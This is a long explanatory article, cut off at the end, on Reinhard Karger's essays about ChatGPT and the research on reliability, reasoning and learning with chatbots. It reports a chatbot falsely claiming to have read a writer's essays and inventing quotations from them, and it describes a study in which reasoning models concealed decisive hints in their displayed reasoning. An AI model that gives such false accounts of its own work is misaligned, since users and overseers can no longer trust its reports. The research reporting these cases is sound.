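# Reinhard Karger on ChatGPT and large language models since 2022

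## Who is Reinhard Karger, and what has Karger published about ChatGPT?

Reinhard Karger is a theoretical linguist and a corporate spokesman of the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence (DFKI). Karger was explaining artificial intelligence to the public years before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Karger discusses the technology behind ChatGPT at length in three guest essays for the Frankfurter Allgemeine Zeitung, a German national daily: *Machine Intelligence and Human Uniqueness* (2024), *Chatbots are not conversation partners* (2025) and *The Brain is not the Benchmark* (2026). In all three, Karger argues that chatbots are useful tools whose output is only possibly correct, and that research should aim for machines whose answers people can rely on.

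### Career and post

Karger studied theoretical linguistics and philosophy in Wuppertal and worked as an assistant at the chair of computational linguistics at Saarland University, according to Medientage's short profile, *Reinhard Karger*. Karger joined DFKI in Saarbrücken in 1993, became its corporate spokesman in 2011 and has sat on its supervisory board since May 2022. From 2014 to 2017 Karger was also president of the German Society for Information and Knowledge. Karger's academic training shows in the essays, which draw far more on Kant, Hume, Jürgen Habermas and the anthropologist Michael Tomasello than on machine-learning research, and report no experiments.

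The contact box below the January 2025 essay lists Andreas Schepers, rather than Karger, as press contact, with the title "Corporate Spokesman". But a DFKI release on the supervisory board's meeting of 20 November 2025 gives Schepers's title as "Co-Corporate Spokesman", which suggests a shared post. The press contact below the January 2026 essay is again Karger, as *Unternehmenssprecher* (corporate spokesman), so the contact boxes are not evidence that Karger has left. DFKI's online list of supervisory board members in August 2026 still included Karger, under the company KIBG GmbH, alongside people from Microsoft Germany, Google Germany, NVIDIA, SAP and BMW.

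DFKI's *KI als Transformator* describes the institute as a non-profit public-private partnership dating from 1988, with sites including Kaiserslautern, Saarbrücken, Bremen and Lower Saxony. In the lecture slides *Künstliche Intelligenz + Mensch*, Karger (2019) put its staff at 1,000 and its research volume at 49 million euros, and noted that it depends on project funding and receives no basic funding. An institute financed this way gains when governments and companies pay for new research, and the 2026 essay calls for a programme worth 600 million euros. Karger's argument may still be right, but this interest is a reason to look for support outside DFKI as well.

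Karger is DFKI's spokesman, but the three essays appeared under Karger's own name and, unlike a press release, do not speak for the organisation. The FAZ printed them as guest articles, and DFKI put English versions on its website with Karger's job title at the end. DFKI is therefore content to be associated with them, but they are neither decisions of its management nor findings of its research departments, and a DFKI scientist could reject any sentence in them. In *Artificial Intelligence* (2017), an interview for dotmagazine, the magazine of the German internet industry association eco, Karger used "we" to mean DFKI when describing its AI research since 1988 and its definition of AI. In the essays, "we" usually means society at large, and DFKI plays no part in the argument.

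### How a language model produces text

ChatGPT and similar chatbots use a large language model, a neural network trained on large amounts of text to predict the next piece of text. A neural network is a program with a great many numbers that training gradually adjusts until the output fits the examples. In *How impressively ChatGPT works is still astonishing even to me*, an interview with the German research network TRR 318, the computational linguist Henning Wachsmuth explains that the model has learned from billions of texts which words typically follow one another, and that it takes the text so far as context and responds with the most likely continuation.

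Given the words "The capital of Saarland is", the model assigns a probability to every possible next piece of text. The probability is high for "Saarbrücken", low for "Trier" and almost zero for "purple". The program picks one of the likely candidates, adds it to the text and runs the model again on the longer text. At each step the model estimates P(next word | all words so far), and the probability of a whole answer is the product of these estimates. Because the program often draws among several likely candidates, the same question can get different answers.

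Nothing in this loop requires the result to be true. When the training texts state a fact often, the likely continuation is usually true, but for rare facts it may be false. If someone asks for a book on an obscure subject, the model may produce a plausible surname, a fitting title, a university press and a year, each a likely next step, and together they may describe a book that nobody wrote. Fluent output that presents something false or invented as fact is fabrication, often called hallucination. Rolf Drechsler, who heads DFKI's research department for cyber-physical systems, gave Wenke (2026) the examples of a fictitious book and a non-existent scientific reference in *Erklärbare KI*. Developers now train their models further on human ratings and on problems with checkable answers, and many chatbots can search the web or run a program before they reply. These additions make correct answers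 more likely, but the model still generates its sentences through the same loop.

### Symbolic and sub-symbolic AI

Karger's essays place language models in a much older dispute about whether to give a machine rules or let it learn from data. Symbolic AI applies explicit rules to symbols. In Wenke's example, the early researchers would define a chair as having four legs, a seat and a backrest. Anyone can read such a rule and see why the program called an object a chair, but the rule fails for three-legged chairs and beanbags, and the real world has more exceptions than anyone can write down. Sub-symbolic AI, which includes neural networks, needs no definition because it learns from masses of examples. It handles unusual cases much better, but what it has learned is stored in millions or billions of numbers, and nobody can simply read a reason from them.

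In the 2024 essay, Karger explains the contrast from a linguist's perspective. A symbolic system derives the meaning of a whole from the meaning of its parts and how they are connected, so a person can follow each step and show where it fails. A neural network runs massively parallel processes without identifiable intermediate steps of thought. People can judge the quality of its result but cannot reconstruct how it came about. Karger says they can therefore accept or validate the result but not verify it. That is enough for many tasks. For example, a speaker can tell at a glance whether a dictation program has recognised the word they said. It is not enough for a conclusion, which can be false even when its sequence of words is highly probable.

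Karger credits symbolic systems with remaining ahead in logical reasoning and in building consistent knowledge graphs (networks of facts and their relations), and neural networks with recognising speech, translating and identifying objects better than rules ever did. Karger also describes the dispute as a human one, in which the two research communities compete for recognition, careers and money, and each is drawn to doing everything with a single method.

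The contrast concerns how each method reaches a result, not whether the result is true. A rule system with a false rule will derive falsehoods in transparent steps, but symbolic AI makes it possible to find the false rule. Karger hopes for hybrid systems that join the two methods, an idea already current in Saarbrücken when his 2024 essay appeared. In May 2023, Informationsdienst Wissenschaft, a German science news service, had announced a research training group there on "neuroexplicit" models, with DFKI as a partner and about 7.5 million euros from the German Research Foundation over five years. Karger uses "neuro-explicit" in his essay as one of the names for the hybrid approach.

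### What Karger held before ChatGPT

In the 2017 interview, Karger defined AI as the digitisation of the human capacity for knowledge, meaning a collection of separate abilities such as turning speech into text, grasping what the speaker means, understanding an image or stepping aside for someone in the street. A machine that performs one of these tasks displays AI only in that respect. The definition does not mention a machine mind, and it allows people to assess machines' progress on each ability separately.

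Karger's example was Siri, Apple's voice assistant, which produced astonishing results as a dictation system but frustrated people as a dialogue system. They gave up after a few attempts because its answers missed the point. Siri recognised speech well but understood it poorly. Karger's explanation was that the meaning of an action in its context is so complex that a machine would need a surprisingly comprehensive understanding of the world. Machines did not yet have that, and Karger expected progress to continue through specialised applications. This forecast now looks wrong, since ChatGPT is a general-purpose program. Karger also said that in teaching people would be able to hold "dialog-based, factual conversations with digital assistants". Millions of people would now say that they do so daily, but Karger denies this in a 2025 essay.

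Asked whether AI was meant to replace human beings, Karger compared it to a bicycle, "a quite fantastic machine". In his example, a couple may cycle to a café at the weekend, but the partner comes inside while the bicycle stays locked up at the front.

According to DFKI's invitation, *Künstliche Intelligenz oder Mensch* (2018), Karger moderated a public evening at DFKI on 27 November 2018 about whether AI or humans decide. Karger's lecture slides from April 2019 presented the two as a team, under a title that means "Artificial intelligence + human: together unbeatable!" The slides repeated the 2017 definition, *die Digitalisierung menschlicher Wissensfähigkeiten*, and separated "strong" from "weak" AI. Strong AI aims to create a humanlike artificial being, eventually with consciousness, which Karger associated with Hollywood. Weak AI builds assistants for particular tasks, which Karger presented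 as the market worth billions. One slide marked pattern recognition with a smiling face and understanding in context with a sad one.

The slides also include a case in which the team failed. In March 2018 a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona. Karger quoted the US accident investigators' preliminary report, which said that the software determined 1.3 seconds before impact that the car had to brake hard. Uber had disabled emergency braking under computer control and relied on the human operator, whom the system was not designed to alert. Karger's slide estimates that a car travelling at 43 miles per hour needs 24 metres for an emergency stop and covers 28 metres in 1.3 seconds. The second figure should be 25 metres, because 43 miles per hour is 19.2 metres per second, not 21.6. By the slide's rule of thumb, the car could still have stopped, with one metre to spare instead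 of four. Karger's calculation therefore suggests that the pedestrian might have lived if the software had been allowed to brake, which weakens the case for treating a human supervisor as a sufficient safeguard.

Karger reuses much of this vocabulary after 2022. All three essays define AI as the digitisation of human knowledge skills, with small changes in wording that may be the translators'. Karger also still distinguishes recognising from understanding, and in 2026 calls language models "probabilistic pattern recognizers", although they now generate text as well as classify it. Other tools replace the bicycle, including the pocket calculator in 2026. Karger drops the slogan of the unbeatable team, but in 2024 wants machines to work "hand-in-hand" with people. In 2025 Karger writes of machines as "partners" in the exchange of knowledge, but puts the word in quotation marks and treats such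 partnership as a goal for research.

### The silence of 2023 and the three essays

Karger seems to have said little in public about ChatGPT in its first year. A press release that DFKI (2022) issued under Karger's name on 22 December 2022, about three weeks after the chatbot appeared, is about a former DFKI researcher's election to the supervisory board of the car-parts maker ZF. In the regional press, Kevin Baum, also of DFKI, commented in February 2023 on how Saarland University planned to handle ChatGPT, in an item listed by Saarland Informatics Campus as *Wie die Universität des Saarlandes mit der neuen Software ChatGPT umgehen will* (2023). On 4 April 2023 the website of the broadcaster Saarländischer Rundfunk carried an interview with Baum about the dangers of AI. Saarland Informatics Campus' *Press Review Archive* lists that interview among its coverage from February to May 2023,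 and Karger's name appears in none of those headlines. Karger may well have spoken on the radio or been quoted in an agency report, but Karger's known position on ChatGPT rests on the three FAZ essays, quoted here from DFKI's English versions.

Karger's essay *Machine Intelligence and Human Uniqueness* (2 January 2024) starts from child development. He argues that machines have no feelings, no intentions and no ability to take another's point of view, so social intelligence and morality remain human. He adds that research might still produce machine intelligence that is reliable on matters of knowledge if it combines symbolic and neural methods.

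In *Chatbots are not conversation partners*, published on 6 January 2025, Karger argues that a chatbot produces probable strings of words and makes no claims for which it could give reasons. Karger therefore calls for a "linguistic turn" in AI research, a term for philosophy's shift of focus from the solitary thinking mind to language. The essay also introduces "tool realism", Karger's name for judging AI by what it reliably does, without hype or defeatism.

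Karger published *The Brain is not the Benchmark — Humans are* on 12 January 2026. In it, Karger argues that teaching every user to check every answer is expensive and might not work, and that Germany should instead fund research to make AI output as dependable as a calculator's.

Karger's essays about the age of ChatGPT contain little about ChatGPT itself. The three English texts mention it by name once, in 2025, as an example of generative AI. Karger doesn't compare models or analyse any chatbot's answers. Karger objects to the design that all these systems share, and the objection would apply even to a chatbot that was always right.

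## Why does Karger say that a chatbot asserts nothing?

In the 2025 essay, Karger describes assertions as statements for which speakers claim approval and accept liability, intellectually and possibly by contract. The 2026 essay adds that whoever hears an assertion can demand comprehensible reasons or refuse to agree. Karger argues that a chatbot has no access to reasons. When asked why, it generates another likely piece of text, which a person could take for a reason but which nobody intended as one. Its output is therefore only a supposition, which may be correct, but users mistake it for an assertion because the two look the same on the screen.

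Suppose a grant application is due on 31 May. A researcher asks a colleague about the date, and the colleague says, "The deadline is 30 June." The researcher can ask how the colleague knows, and the colleague has to give evidence, such as the funder's letter. If the letter gives 31 May, the colleague must take the statement back, and the researcher will trust the colleague's next statement less. If the colleague only guessed, the researcher would have grounds for complaint even if the guess had been right, because the colleague claimed to know.

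If a chatbot prints the same sentence, the researcher can type the same question. The program may print "According to the funder's website", but it generates those words the same way it generated the date. It may also print an apology, but this is not a retraction, because nobody vouched for the date.

Stone and Stojnić (2026), in *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language*, analyse a real conversation from 2025 that went much like this. The writer Amanda Guinzburg asked ChatGPT to help her choose essays for a literary agent. She sent links, and the chatbot praised the essays. When she asked whether it was actually reading them, it printed "I am actually reading them—every word" and quoted lines that she had not written. Later it explained that it could usually read pieces on one website but not on another, but it had not read her essays on either. Its explanations suited her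 questions but did not describe what the program had done. This is a single, extreme case, but Karger's account predicts this kind of failure.

Two things weaken the contrast with the colleague. A chatbot that searches the web can link to the funder's page, which gives the researcher a reason to believe the date, though that reason comes from the page rather than the chatbot. People can also assert things through objects. A railway company vouches for its printed timetable, and an AI company could vouch for its chatbot's answers. Karger notes that companies tell users in the small print to check important information, which amounts to declining to vouch for the answers. The lack of a speaker is therefore partly a business decision, and Karger doesn't consider in his essays what would change if a company did vouch for its chatbot's answers.

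### What the argument takes from Habermas and Kant

Karger's picture of discourse comes from Jürgen Habermas. Participants exchange statements as equals, are truthful, can take each other's point of view and let the better argument decide. The "linguistic turn" adds a theory of how people become selves, in which others address an infant as "you" and the infant discovers itself as an "I" through language. Karger concludes that language is more than a surface, and that a machine trained on the surface lacks what makes someone a conversation partner. The argument about assertion depends only on the idea that asserting something creates an obligation to other people, which could be right even if the theory of infancy were wrong.

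Karger takes from Kant a distinction between understanding, which applies concepts to what we sense, and reason, which draws conclusions from principles. Karger compares neural networks to perception and understanding because they classify things, much as a fly classifies an approaching hand as a danger, but they lack reason. Karger also writes that language models work "without any understanding of content", but there "understanding" has its everyday sense of grasping what is meant.

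Karger also claims that chatbot output is unreliable, that the models do not reason or understand, and that a displayed "thinking process" is disinformation. None of these claims follows from his argument about assertion, so each needs separate evidence. For example, a timetable can be reliable even though it asserts nothing.

### How unreliable is the output?

The claim about unreliability has the best support. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, explain why fabrication would arise even if every training text were true. They compare writing a valid answer with the easier job of judging whether a given answer is valid. Anyone can turn a language model into such a judge by counting an answer as valid when the model gives it a probability above a certain threshold. If the judge is often wrong, the writer must be too:

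error rate in writing ≥ 2 × error rate in judging − |V|/|E| − δ

Here |V| is the number of valid answers, |E| is the number of plausible wrong ones, and δ measures how badly the model's probabilities are calibrated. Each birthday has one right date and 364 wrong ones, so |V|/|E| is tiny, and δ is usually small after the first stage of training. If a birthday never occurs in the training text, the judge has no information about it, so the writer will get it wrong as well. Kalai and colleagues derive the rule of thumb that if 20 per cent of the birthdays in the training data appear exactly once, the model should fabricate at least 20 per cent of birthdays after that first stage. They asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday three times, telling it to answer only if it knew, and it gave three different wrong dates.

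Later training could teach a model to print "I don't know", but developers mostly reward it for guessing. Of ten widely used tests that Kalai and colleagues examined, nine give no credit for admitting ignorance, so a guess can only raise the score. They propose stating a confidence threshold t in each question and deducting t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. At a threshold of 90 per cent, a wrong answer loses nine points and a correct one earns one, so guessing improves the expected score only if the answer is more than 90 per cent likely to be right.

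This research supports Karger's description of the output but not the whole diagnosis. Karger blames the production of probable word sequences, but Kalai and colleagues argue that human speakers also produce one word at a time, and that their result holds for any model fitted to the distribution of texts, however it generates them. They also say that fabrication is inevitable only for models that have completed just the first training stage. A very limited chatbot that had a fixed list of answers and a calculator, and otherwise printed "I don't know", would never fabricate. Three of the four authors work at OpenAI, which has an interest in presenting the fault as curable, but this does not affect the validity of the inequality they proved.

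Karger could find further support in how theorists define the problem. *Innovation* (2026), a mathematical paper on fabrication, points out that the framework Kalai and Santosh Vempala introduced in 2024 has no semantic notion of truth and defines a "fact" as a statement that belongs to the source of the training documents. By that definition, a model trained on Wikipedia fabricates exactly when it produces statements absent from Wikipedia, whether or not they are true. Karger makes much the same complaint, that the model has text to go on and the text's connection to the world depends on the people who wrote it.

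*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 current models on 544 questions that people find easy, such as how many of the coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in families of four close variants. On a single try, the five best models answered 96 to 98 per cent correctly. When a model had to be right every time, across repeated runs and all the variants in a family, the average for those five fell to 85.8 per cent. The same models could solve every family when allowed several tries, so they had the ability but did not use it reliably.

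These figures do not measure the error rate in everyday use, because Kelly and colleagues built the families from questions that at least one model had already got wrong, and 73 per cent of the wrong answers involved visual perception. They do show why a high score on one attempt is not enough for Karger. His standard is the pocket calculator, and nobody would keep one that gave a different sum on the fourth attempt. But his phrase "possibly correct" is too broad, because it covers both a model that is right half the time and one that is right 98 per cent of the time, and that difference matters a great deal to most users.

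### Do the models reason?

In January 2026, Karger wrote that language models "cannot reason conceptually". On 20 November 2026, the number theorist Levent Alpöge, who works at Anthropic, published a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he found with the company's model Claude. The hypothesis, which dates from 1859, is that all non-trivial zeros of the zeta function, which encodes the prime numbers, lie on a single line. This tightly limits how far the number of primes can stray from its expected value. According to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026), Alpöge guided the search from a simpler mathematical setting and credits Claude with a crucial suggestion late in the argument.

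The proof consists of about 17 million lines of code for Lean, a program that checks every step of a proof against fixed rules. According to *“AI攻克黎曼猜想”获Lean数学社区认证* (2026), from the Chinese science news site 科学网, the Lean community tested the proof using the statement of the hypothesis from Lean's standard mathematical library, to make sure the code proved the right thing. Dozens of researchers compiled the code without errors, and several independently written checkers accepted the result. The community declared its "full confidence" in the proof the next day, according to Slashdot's *The New 'Riemann Hypothesis' Proof Has Been Confirmed in Mathlib/Lean Communities* (2026).

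Progress over the year was fast. In February, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), by more than 100 experts, still listed mathematical problems that require novel insight among the tasks that most experts thought AI could not do. Howlett (2026) reported in *AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet* that the best model solved six or seven of ten research-level problems in June. Kelly and colleagues also mention that AI helped make formally verified progress on the Navier–Stokes problem about the flow of fluids.

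If reasoning means drawing conclusions from principles, as Karger explains Kant's term, these results refute the claim that language models cannot reason. Karger could answer that a mathematician steered the search and that Lean, a symbolic system, provided the certainty. Both points are true, but a checker only accepts or rejects steps, and someone or something has to find them. Karger could also say that reason is a conscious inner dialogue, which no proof can demonstrate. That would protect the claim, but the claim would then predict nothing about what the models can or cannot produce.

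The proof fits Karger's view of assertion surprisingly well. It contains a reason for every step but hardly offers the comprehensible reasons that Karger wants a speaker to give. The prose version runs to more than 250,000 pages and remains unpublished, according to 科学网, and the mathematician Terence Tao expects that the field will need a long time to digest the proof. The assertion came from the people involved. Maier (2026) notes in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in 17 Million Lines* that Alpöge's four-page announcement opens by saying that he believes he has discovered a proof, working with Claude. Alpöge and the Lean community put their professional reputations behind the result, while Claude put nothing behind it.

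### Can a sentence mean something if nobody means it?

Karger often writes as if chatbots produced just strings of words. Stone and Stojnić disagree. They argue that if Claude outputs "Madrid is the capital of Spain", that is a true English sentence with its ordinary meaning. Many philosophers of language deny this because they think meaningful speech requires an intention to communicate, which chatbots probably lack. Stone and Stojnić reply that meaning is "a low bar". They say it rests on social conventions about words, and that even people sometimes produce sentences that don't match what they had in mind. They add that anyone who accuses a chatbot of fabrication already accepts that its sentences mean something, since a meaningless string cannot be false.

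This objection also applies to Karger, because only something with a meaning can be "possibly correct". But Karger can stop talking of strings and keep the argument. Stone and Stojnić expressly leave open whether Claude itself means that Madrid is the capital of Spain, and they don't assume that a chatbot performs any speech act. A sentence in a phrasebook is meaningful and may be true, although nobody is asserting it. Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever, whom Stone and Stojnić discuss, pose a more serious challenge. They want to rethink the philosophy of language so that it no longer centres on human-like speakers. If they are right, Karger cannot simply take the human case as the definition of assertion.

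The philosopher Sybille Krämer accepts that chatbots do not understand language but denies that this is a defect. In the essay *How should the generative power of Large Language Models (LLMs) be interpreted?* (2025), Krämer calls them "meaning-blind" and compares them to written arithmetic. A person can multiply on paper by following rules for moving figures, without knowing why the rules work. People calculated with zero for centuries before George Boole's idea of an empty set gave the sign a suitable logical interpretation. Krämer argues that tools are useful because they differ from people, so chatbots should not be judged by how much they resemble a human conversation partner.

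Karger's favourite example, the calculator, doesn't understand meaning at all. The best reply Karger could make is that the rules of arithmetic lead from correct figures to correct figures, even if the person or machine applying them understands nothing, while the statistics of word sequences offer no such guarantee. On this reading, the problem is the missing guarantee, and the missing understanding matters only because a person who understood the text might notice the mistake.

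### Is the displayed "thinking process" disinformation?

Many chatbots now show intermediate text before they answer, often under a label such as "thinking". In January 2025, Karger wrote that such displays entertain the user and are "an act of disinformation because the AI system does not think". The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), published the same month, explained that developers had begun to let trained models use more computation on a problem by writing such text, called a "chain of thought", which breaks the problem into simpler steps.

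The steps affect the answer. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 ten times how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", and it answered two or three. The related model DeepSeek-R1, which writes out its reasoning, went through the word letter by letter and found one. The task is hard without that step because the model receives the word in chunks such as "EEP" and "SEE", not as single letters. Once it has written the letters, they become part of the text from which it generates the rest. So Karger is wrong to treat the display as entertainment. Kelly and colleagues, though, found that extra reasoning helped far less on visual questions than on text and symbols.

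Text that helps a model produce an answer can still misrepresent how the model reached it. Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic tested this in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). They put hints into multiple-choice questions and looked at cases in which a hint had changed the model's answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its written reasoning only about a quarter of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 39 per cent of the time. In the other cases, a reader would have seen plausible reasoning that left out the decisive hint. Karger's warning is therefore sound if it means that users should not take the displayed reasoning as a faithful record. But "disinformation" is too strong a word for text that often improves the answer, even if "thinking" is a flattering one.

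### Will more data and computing power solve the problem?

Karger does not dispute that larger models trained on more data have become much better. In the 2025 essay, Karger objects to the scaling hypothesis, the view that reaching and surpassing human intelligence is now a matter of resources and investment. To show that researchers disagree, Karger quotes the *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* of May 2024 on whether scaling up and refining existing techniques would bring rapid progress or whether unpredictable breakthroughs are necessary. According to the sceptics described in the passage, recent progress has not overcome challenges such as common sense reasoning and flexible world models, which are internal models that let a system predict what will happen.

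Karger's 2026 essay quotes the interim report accurately, but gives only the sceptical side of the debate. The report also says that some researchers thought much more computing power, perhaps with moderate conceptual innovations, could lead to systems that match or surpass people at most cognitive tasks. It adds that the opposing views are not necessarily incompatible. The essay still relies on the interim report, although the full report had come out a year earlier.

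According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which appeared a few weeks after Karger's third essay, improvements since January 2025 had come increasingly from later training stages and from extra computation when the models are used, rather than from model size alone. Karger's description of the technology leaves out that, in training on problems with checkable answers, correctness helps determine which text is probable.

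The 2026 report finds little agreement among experts about what comes next, including whether the gains in reasoning will carry over from mathematics and programming to other fields. It considers it feasible for the computing power used to train the largest models to grow 125-fold by 2030, and it presents four plausible scenarios, from a standstill to accelerating progress. The proofs of autumn 2026 favour the researchers who expected much from scaling and refining existing techniques. The sceptics have the better case on fabrication so far, since neither larger models nor longer reasoning has eliminated it.

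## What does Karger think chatbots are good for in learning, work and voting?

Karger's practical advice in the 2025 essay comes down to relying on a tool's output only where you can judge it yourself. Speakers can easily check dictation because they know what they said. It saves them time, though they learn nothing new from reading their own words. He says people should likewise use machine translation only if they can assess the result in the target language.

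Karger thinks generative AI can fill the gap between passive and active skills. Most people understand a foreign language better than they speak it. A German engineer who reads English comfortably but writes it slowly can have a chatbot draft an English letter, then read the draft to check it. By Karger's reasoning, an engineer who reads no Japanese should not send a Japanese letter written this way, because they could not check it.

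Reading well is not always enough, however. Schmid, Blanc and colleagues (2023), in *Schule und KI* ("School and AI"), warn that a translation program can drop a "not" or get a technical term wrong. The sentence may still read smoothly, so the engineer would notice the error only by comparing it with the original. The rule also ignores how serious a mistake would be. Taken literally, it would stop a tourist in Tokyo from translating a menu, where the worst result is usually ordering the wrong dish.

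A program's reading of a medical image is harder to check than a dictated text, because someone who dictates already knows what the text should say, while a radiologist may learn the right answer only from a biopsy. Karger explains in *The Brain is not the Benchmark — Humans are* (2026) that doctors learn to spot a possible tumour on an X-ray through supervised training and years of practice, so they can take a second look at any spot that a program marks. But if the program marks nothing, the radiologist has to read the whole image to find out whether it missed something, which uses up much of the time saved.

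### Can people learn from a chatbot?

Karger writes that chatbots can serve as "teachers" only for people who already know the subject and want to update their knowledge. Beginners cannot tell a true answer from a false one. They cannot check a human teacher either, but Karger says we trust people in advance, and people can justify that trust by naming sources and giving reasons.

Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, tested something close to this claim. In spring 2025 they gave 211 undergraduates at Middlebury College in the United States up to 35 minutes to learn about one topic (blockchain, carbon capture or the gene-editing method CRISPR) and write an essay about it. The students had answered only 30 per cent of the questions correctly on a first test of these topics. Contractor and Reyes randomly chose which students could use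 AI, which in practice was almost always ChatGPT with GPT-4o. No one could use AI in the later tests.

Students with access to AI scored 7.2 percentage points higher on a test straight afterwards than the others, who averaged 56.3 per cent. Some had broken the test rules, which Contractor and Reyes estimate explains about a fifth of the gain. A week later, when nobody broke the rules, the lead was 3.9 points. If AI made no difference, a gap at least that large would still occur about seven times in a hundred. In essays the students wrote that week without AI, graders rated the AI group's factual accuracy slightly higher, though the difference was not statistically significant. So there is no sign that these students had absorbed more errors. They also had an introductory text and the web to compare the chatbot's answers with.

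In *StudentBench*, Northcutt, Hasmani and colleagues (2026) at the company Handshake AI compared human experts with 13 AI tutors based on newer models, from the small open model Gemma 4 31B to GPT-5.5 Pro. The 2,383 students were practising for the GRE, an admission test for graduate schools. Scores rose by about 6 percentage points more after an hour of AI tutoring than after watching unrelated videos. Human tutors did 0.58 points better, a difference small enough for Northcutt and colleagues to call the two equivalent overall and in mathematics, but they could not establish this for the verbal section. GRE mathematics overlaps with school mathematics, so some students may have been refreshing old knowledge, a use of chatbots that Karger accepts.

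Using a chatbot without guidance can harm pupils' learning. *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) reports a trial from autumn 2023 with nearly 1,000 pupils at a Turkish high school. The pupils had four 90-minute mathematics sessions, according to PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*. One group practised with textbooks and notes, another with an ordinary chat version of GPT-4, and a third with a version that gave hints but withheld the answers. According to KQED's *Kids Who Use ChatGPT as a Study Assistant Do Worse on Tests*, the pupils with ordinary GPT-4 solved 48 per cent more practice problems than the textbook group but did 17 per cent worse on a later test without AI. Those who got hints solved 127 per cent more practice problems and did about as well on the test as the textbook group.

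Bastani and colleagues conclude that pupils had used GPT-4 as a "crutch". Karger worries about learners who believe false answers, but this kind of reliance can harm learning even if every answer is right. His model of a reliable tool is the calculator, and a child who uses one for every sum may still not learn to multiply. Contractor and Reyes saw a similar pattern in their chat logs. The few students who had ChatGPT do the work for them handed in much better essays that day, but had lost that advantage a week later, when they wrote alone. Most of the others had asked mainly for explanations, and their test scores held up better.

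In two further trials, teachers rather than learners decided what the AI should do. Li, Bray and colleagues (2026), in *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities*, followed 7,200 students in 55 classes, mostly in applied science and mathematics. Instructors designed AI tools for their own courses, including coaches that asked questions instead of supplying answers. The researchers randomly assigned classes to start at once or wait a term. On exams without AI, scores rose by 0.32 standard deviations, which would move a student from the middle of the group to ahead of about 63 per cent of it. The true effect could plausibly be anywhere from 0.06 to 0.59 standard deviations.

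*AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (LearnLM Team, Google and Eedi, 2025) describes a trial that involved the teacher even more closely, with 165 pupils at five British secondary schools. LearnLM, a Google model adapted for teaching, drafted each chat message, and an expert tutor revised it until it was fit to send. Pupils who received these messages did at least as well on every measure as pupils who chatted with human tutors. The trial provides little evidence of how well LearnLM would do unsupervised, but it shows that someone other than the learner can judge the chatbot's answers.

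Karger's claim is therefore too strong. People do learn unfamiliar material from chatbots. Contractor and Reyes calculate an average gain of 0.19 standard deviations across 14 other studies. The gain depends more on whether learners still do the thinking themselves, and less on what they already know, than Karger suggests.

Researchers at DFKI had taken a milder view before Karger wrote any of the three essays. In November 2023, a year after ChatGPT appeared, Schmid and colleagues at DFKI's educational technology lab and the mmb Institut, a German research company for media and skills, published *Schule und KI*. A foundation commissioned it, according to Deutsche Telekom Stiftung's *Künstliche Intelligenz in der Schule*, a short version for schools.

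Schmid and colleagues share Karger's premises. They call chatbot answers unreliable until checked, and say that pupils often need enough subject knowledge to judge them. Unlike Karger, they also point out that a chatbot has no "learner model", a record of what a pupil knows and still has to learn. Older tutoring programs such as bettermarks, which many German schools use for mathematics, have both a learner model and expert-checked content, but they are very expensive to develop because each subject has to be built separately. Pupils can partly make up for a chatbot's missing model by telling it their age and what they already know.

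Even so, Schmid and colleagues say that pupils can use chatbots as a kind of digital tutor, which may help those too shy to ask questions in class. They want teachers to be able to check and correct what AI systems recommend, and they suggest lessons in which pupils compare generated texts with human ones and practise verifying them. They also propose machine-translated explanations for pupils whose German is too weak for the lesson. These pupils need the translations most, but under Karger's rule they could not use them because they cannot compare them with the German original.

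### Work with a human checker

In the 2024 essay, Karger says that tools make work easier but do not eliminate it. His examples are radiologists who get help with diagnoses and employees of international companies who are delighted with machine translation. Because the tools' output may be wrong, a "human in the loop" often has to decide whether it is suitable before anyone uses it. Karger sees it as a drawback that a person has to explain the machine's result and take responsibility for the consequences.

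Karger says little about job losses in the essays. He opens the 2024 essay with Aristotle's idea that self-acting tools would free masters from needing servants, but does not ask what would become of the servants. Less than three months earlier, Kellermann and Markert (2023) had discussed job losses in *KI in der Arbeitswelt* ("AI in the world of work"), an article also on DFKI's website. They cited an estimate by the International Labour Organization that language models could do a quarter of all office tasks, which would affect women twice as much as men. They thought that office work and customer service could lose the most jobs. Still, they considered AI that assists workers more relevant than full automation, and they argued that Germany's shortage of skilled workers made labour-saving technology especially urgent. These were forecasts made in ChatGPT's first year.

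Karger's assurance that chatbots only make work easier fits today's tools better than the ones he hopes for. Companies need people to check the output because it is unreliable, and he wants research to remove that fault. The 2024 essay calls reliable, autonomous machines necessary for coping with demographic change. If such machines arrive, many checkers will lose that work.

Until then, the rule depends on people who can judge, and people learn to judge by doing the work. If AI takes over the tasks beginners practise on, fewer of them may become good checkers. The evidence that Contractor and Reyes review is mixed. Autor and colleagues found that an AI drafting assistant improved the later unaided work of senior patent lawyers but not of junior ones. Shen and Tamkin found that software developers who used AI to learn an unfamiliar programming library did substantially worse on a test without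 it. But Brynjolfsson and colleagues found signs that customer-support staff had learned from AI help. The finding about lawyers fits Karger's view best, because the people who gained already knew the field.

Checking also takes time. Contractor and Reyes cite Mozannar and colleagues, who found that programmers using the assistant GitHub Copilot spent about a third of their coding time checking and editing its suggestions. In an experiment by Becker and colleagues, experienced developers thought AI had made them about 20 per cent faster, but it had made them 19 per cent slower. Coding tools have improved greatly since those studies, so the figures are probably out of date. But they show a gap in Karger's rule, because people may be able to judge a tool's output and still misjudge whether the tool saves them work.

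### The voter who is supposed to check everything

In the 2026 essay, Karger presents the rule as a dilemma. Chatbot companies invite people to ask anything, then tell them in the small print to check important information. Karger points out that users who follow this advice have to find the sources, look for others and compare them, which is the effort they wanted to avoid by using a chatbot. They would have to work like scientists, which anyone can learn to do but which takes energy and self-discipline.

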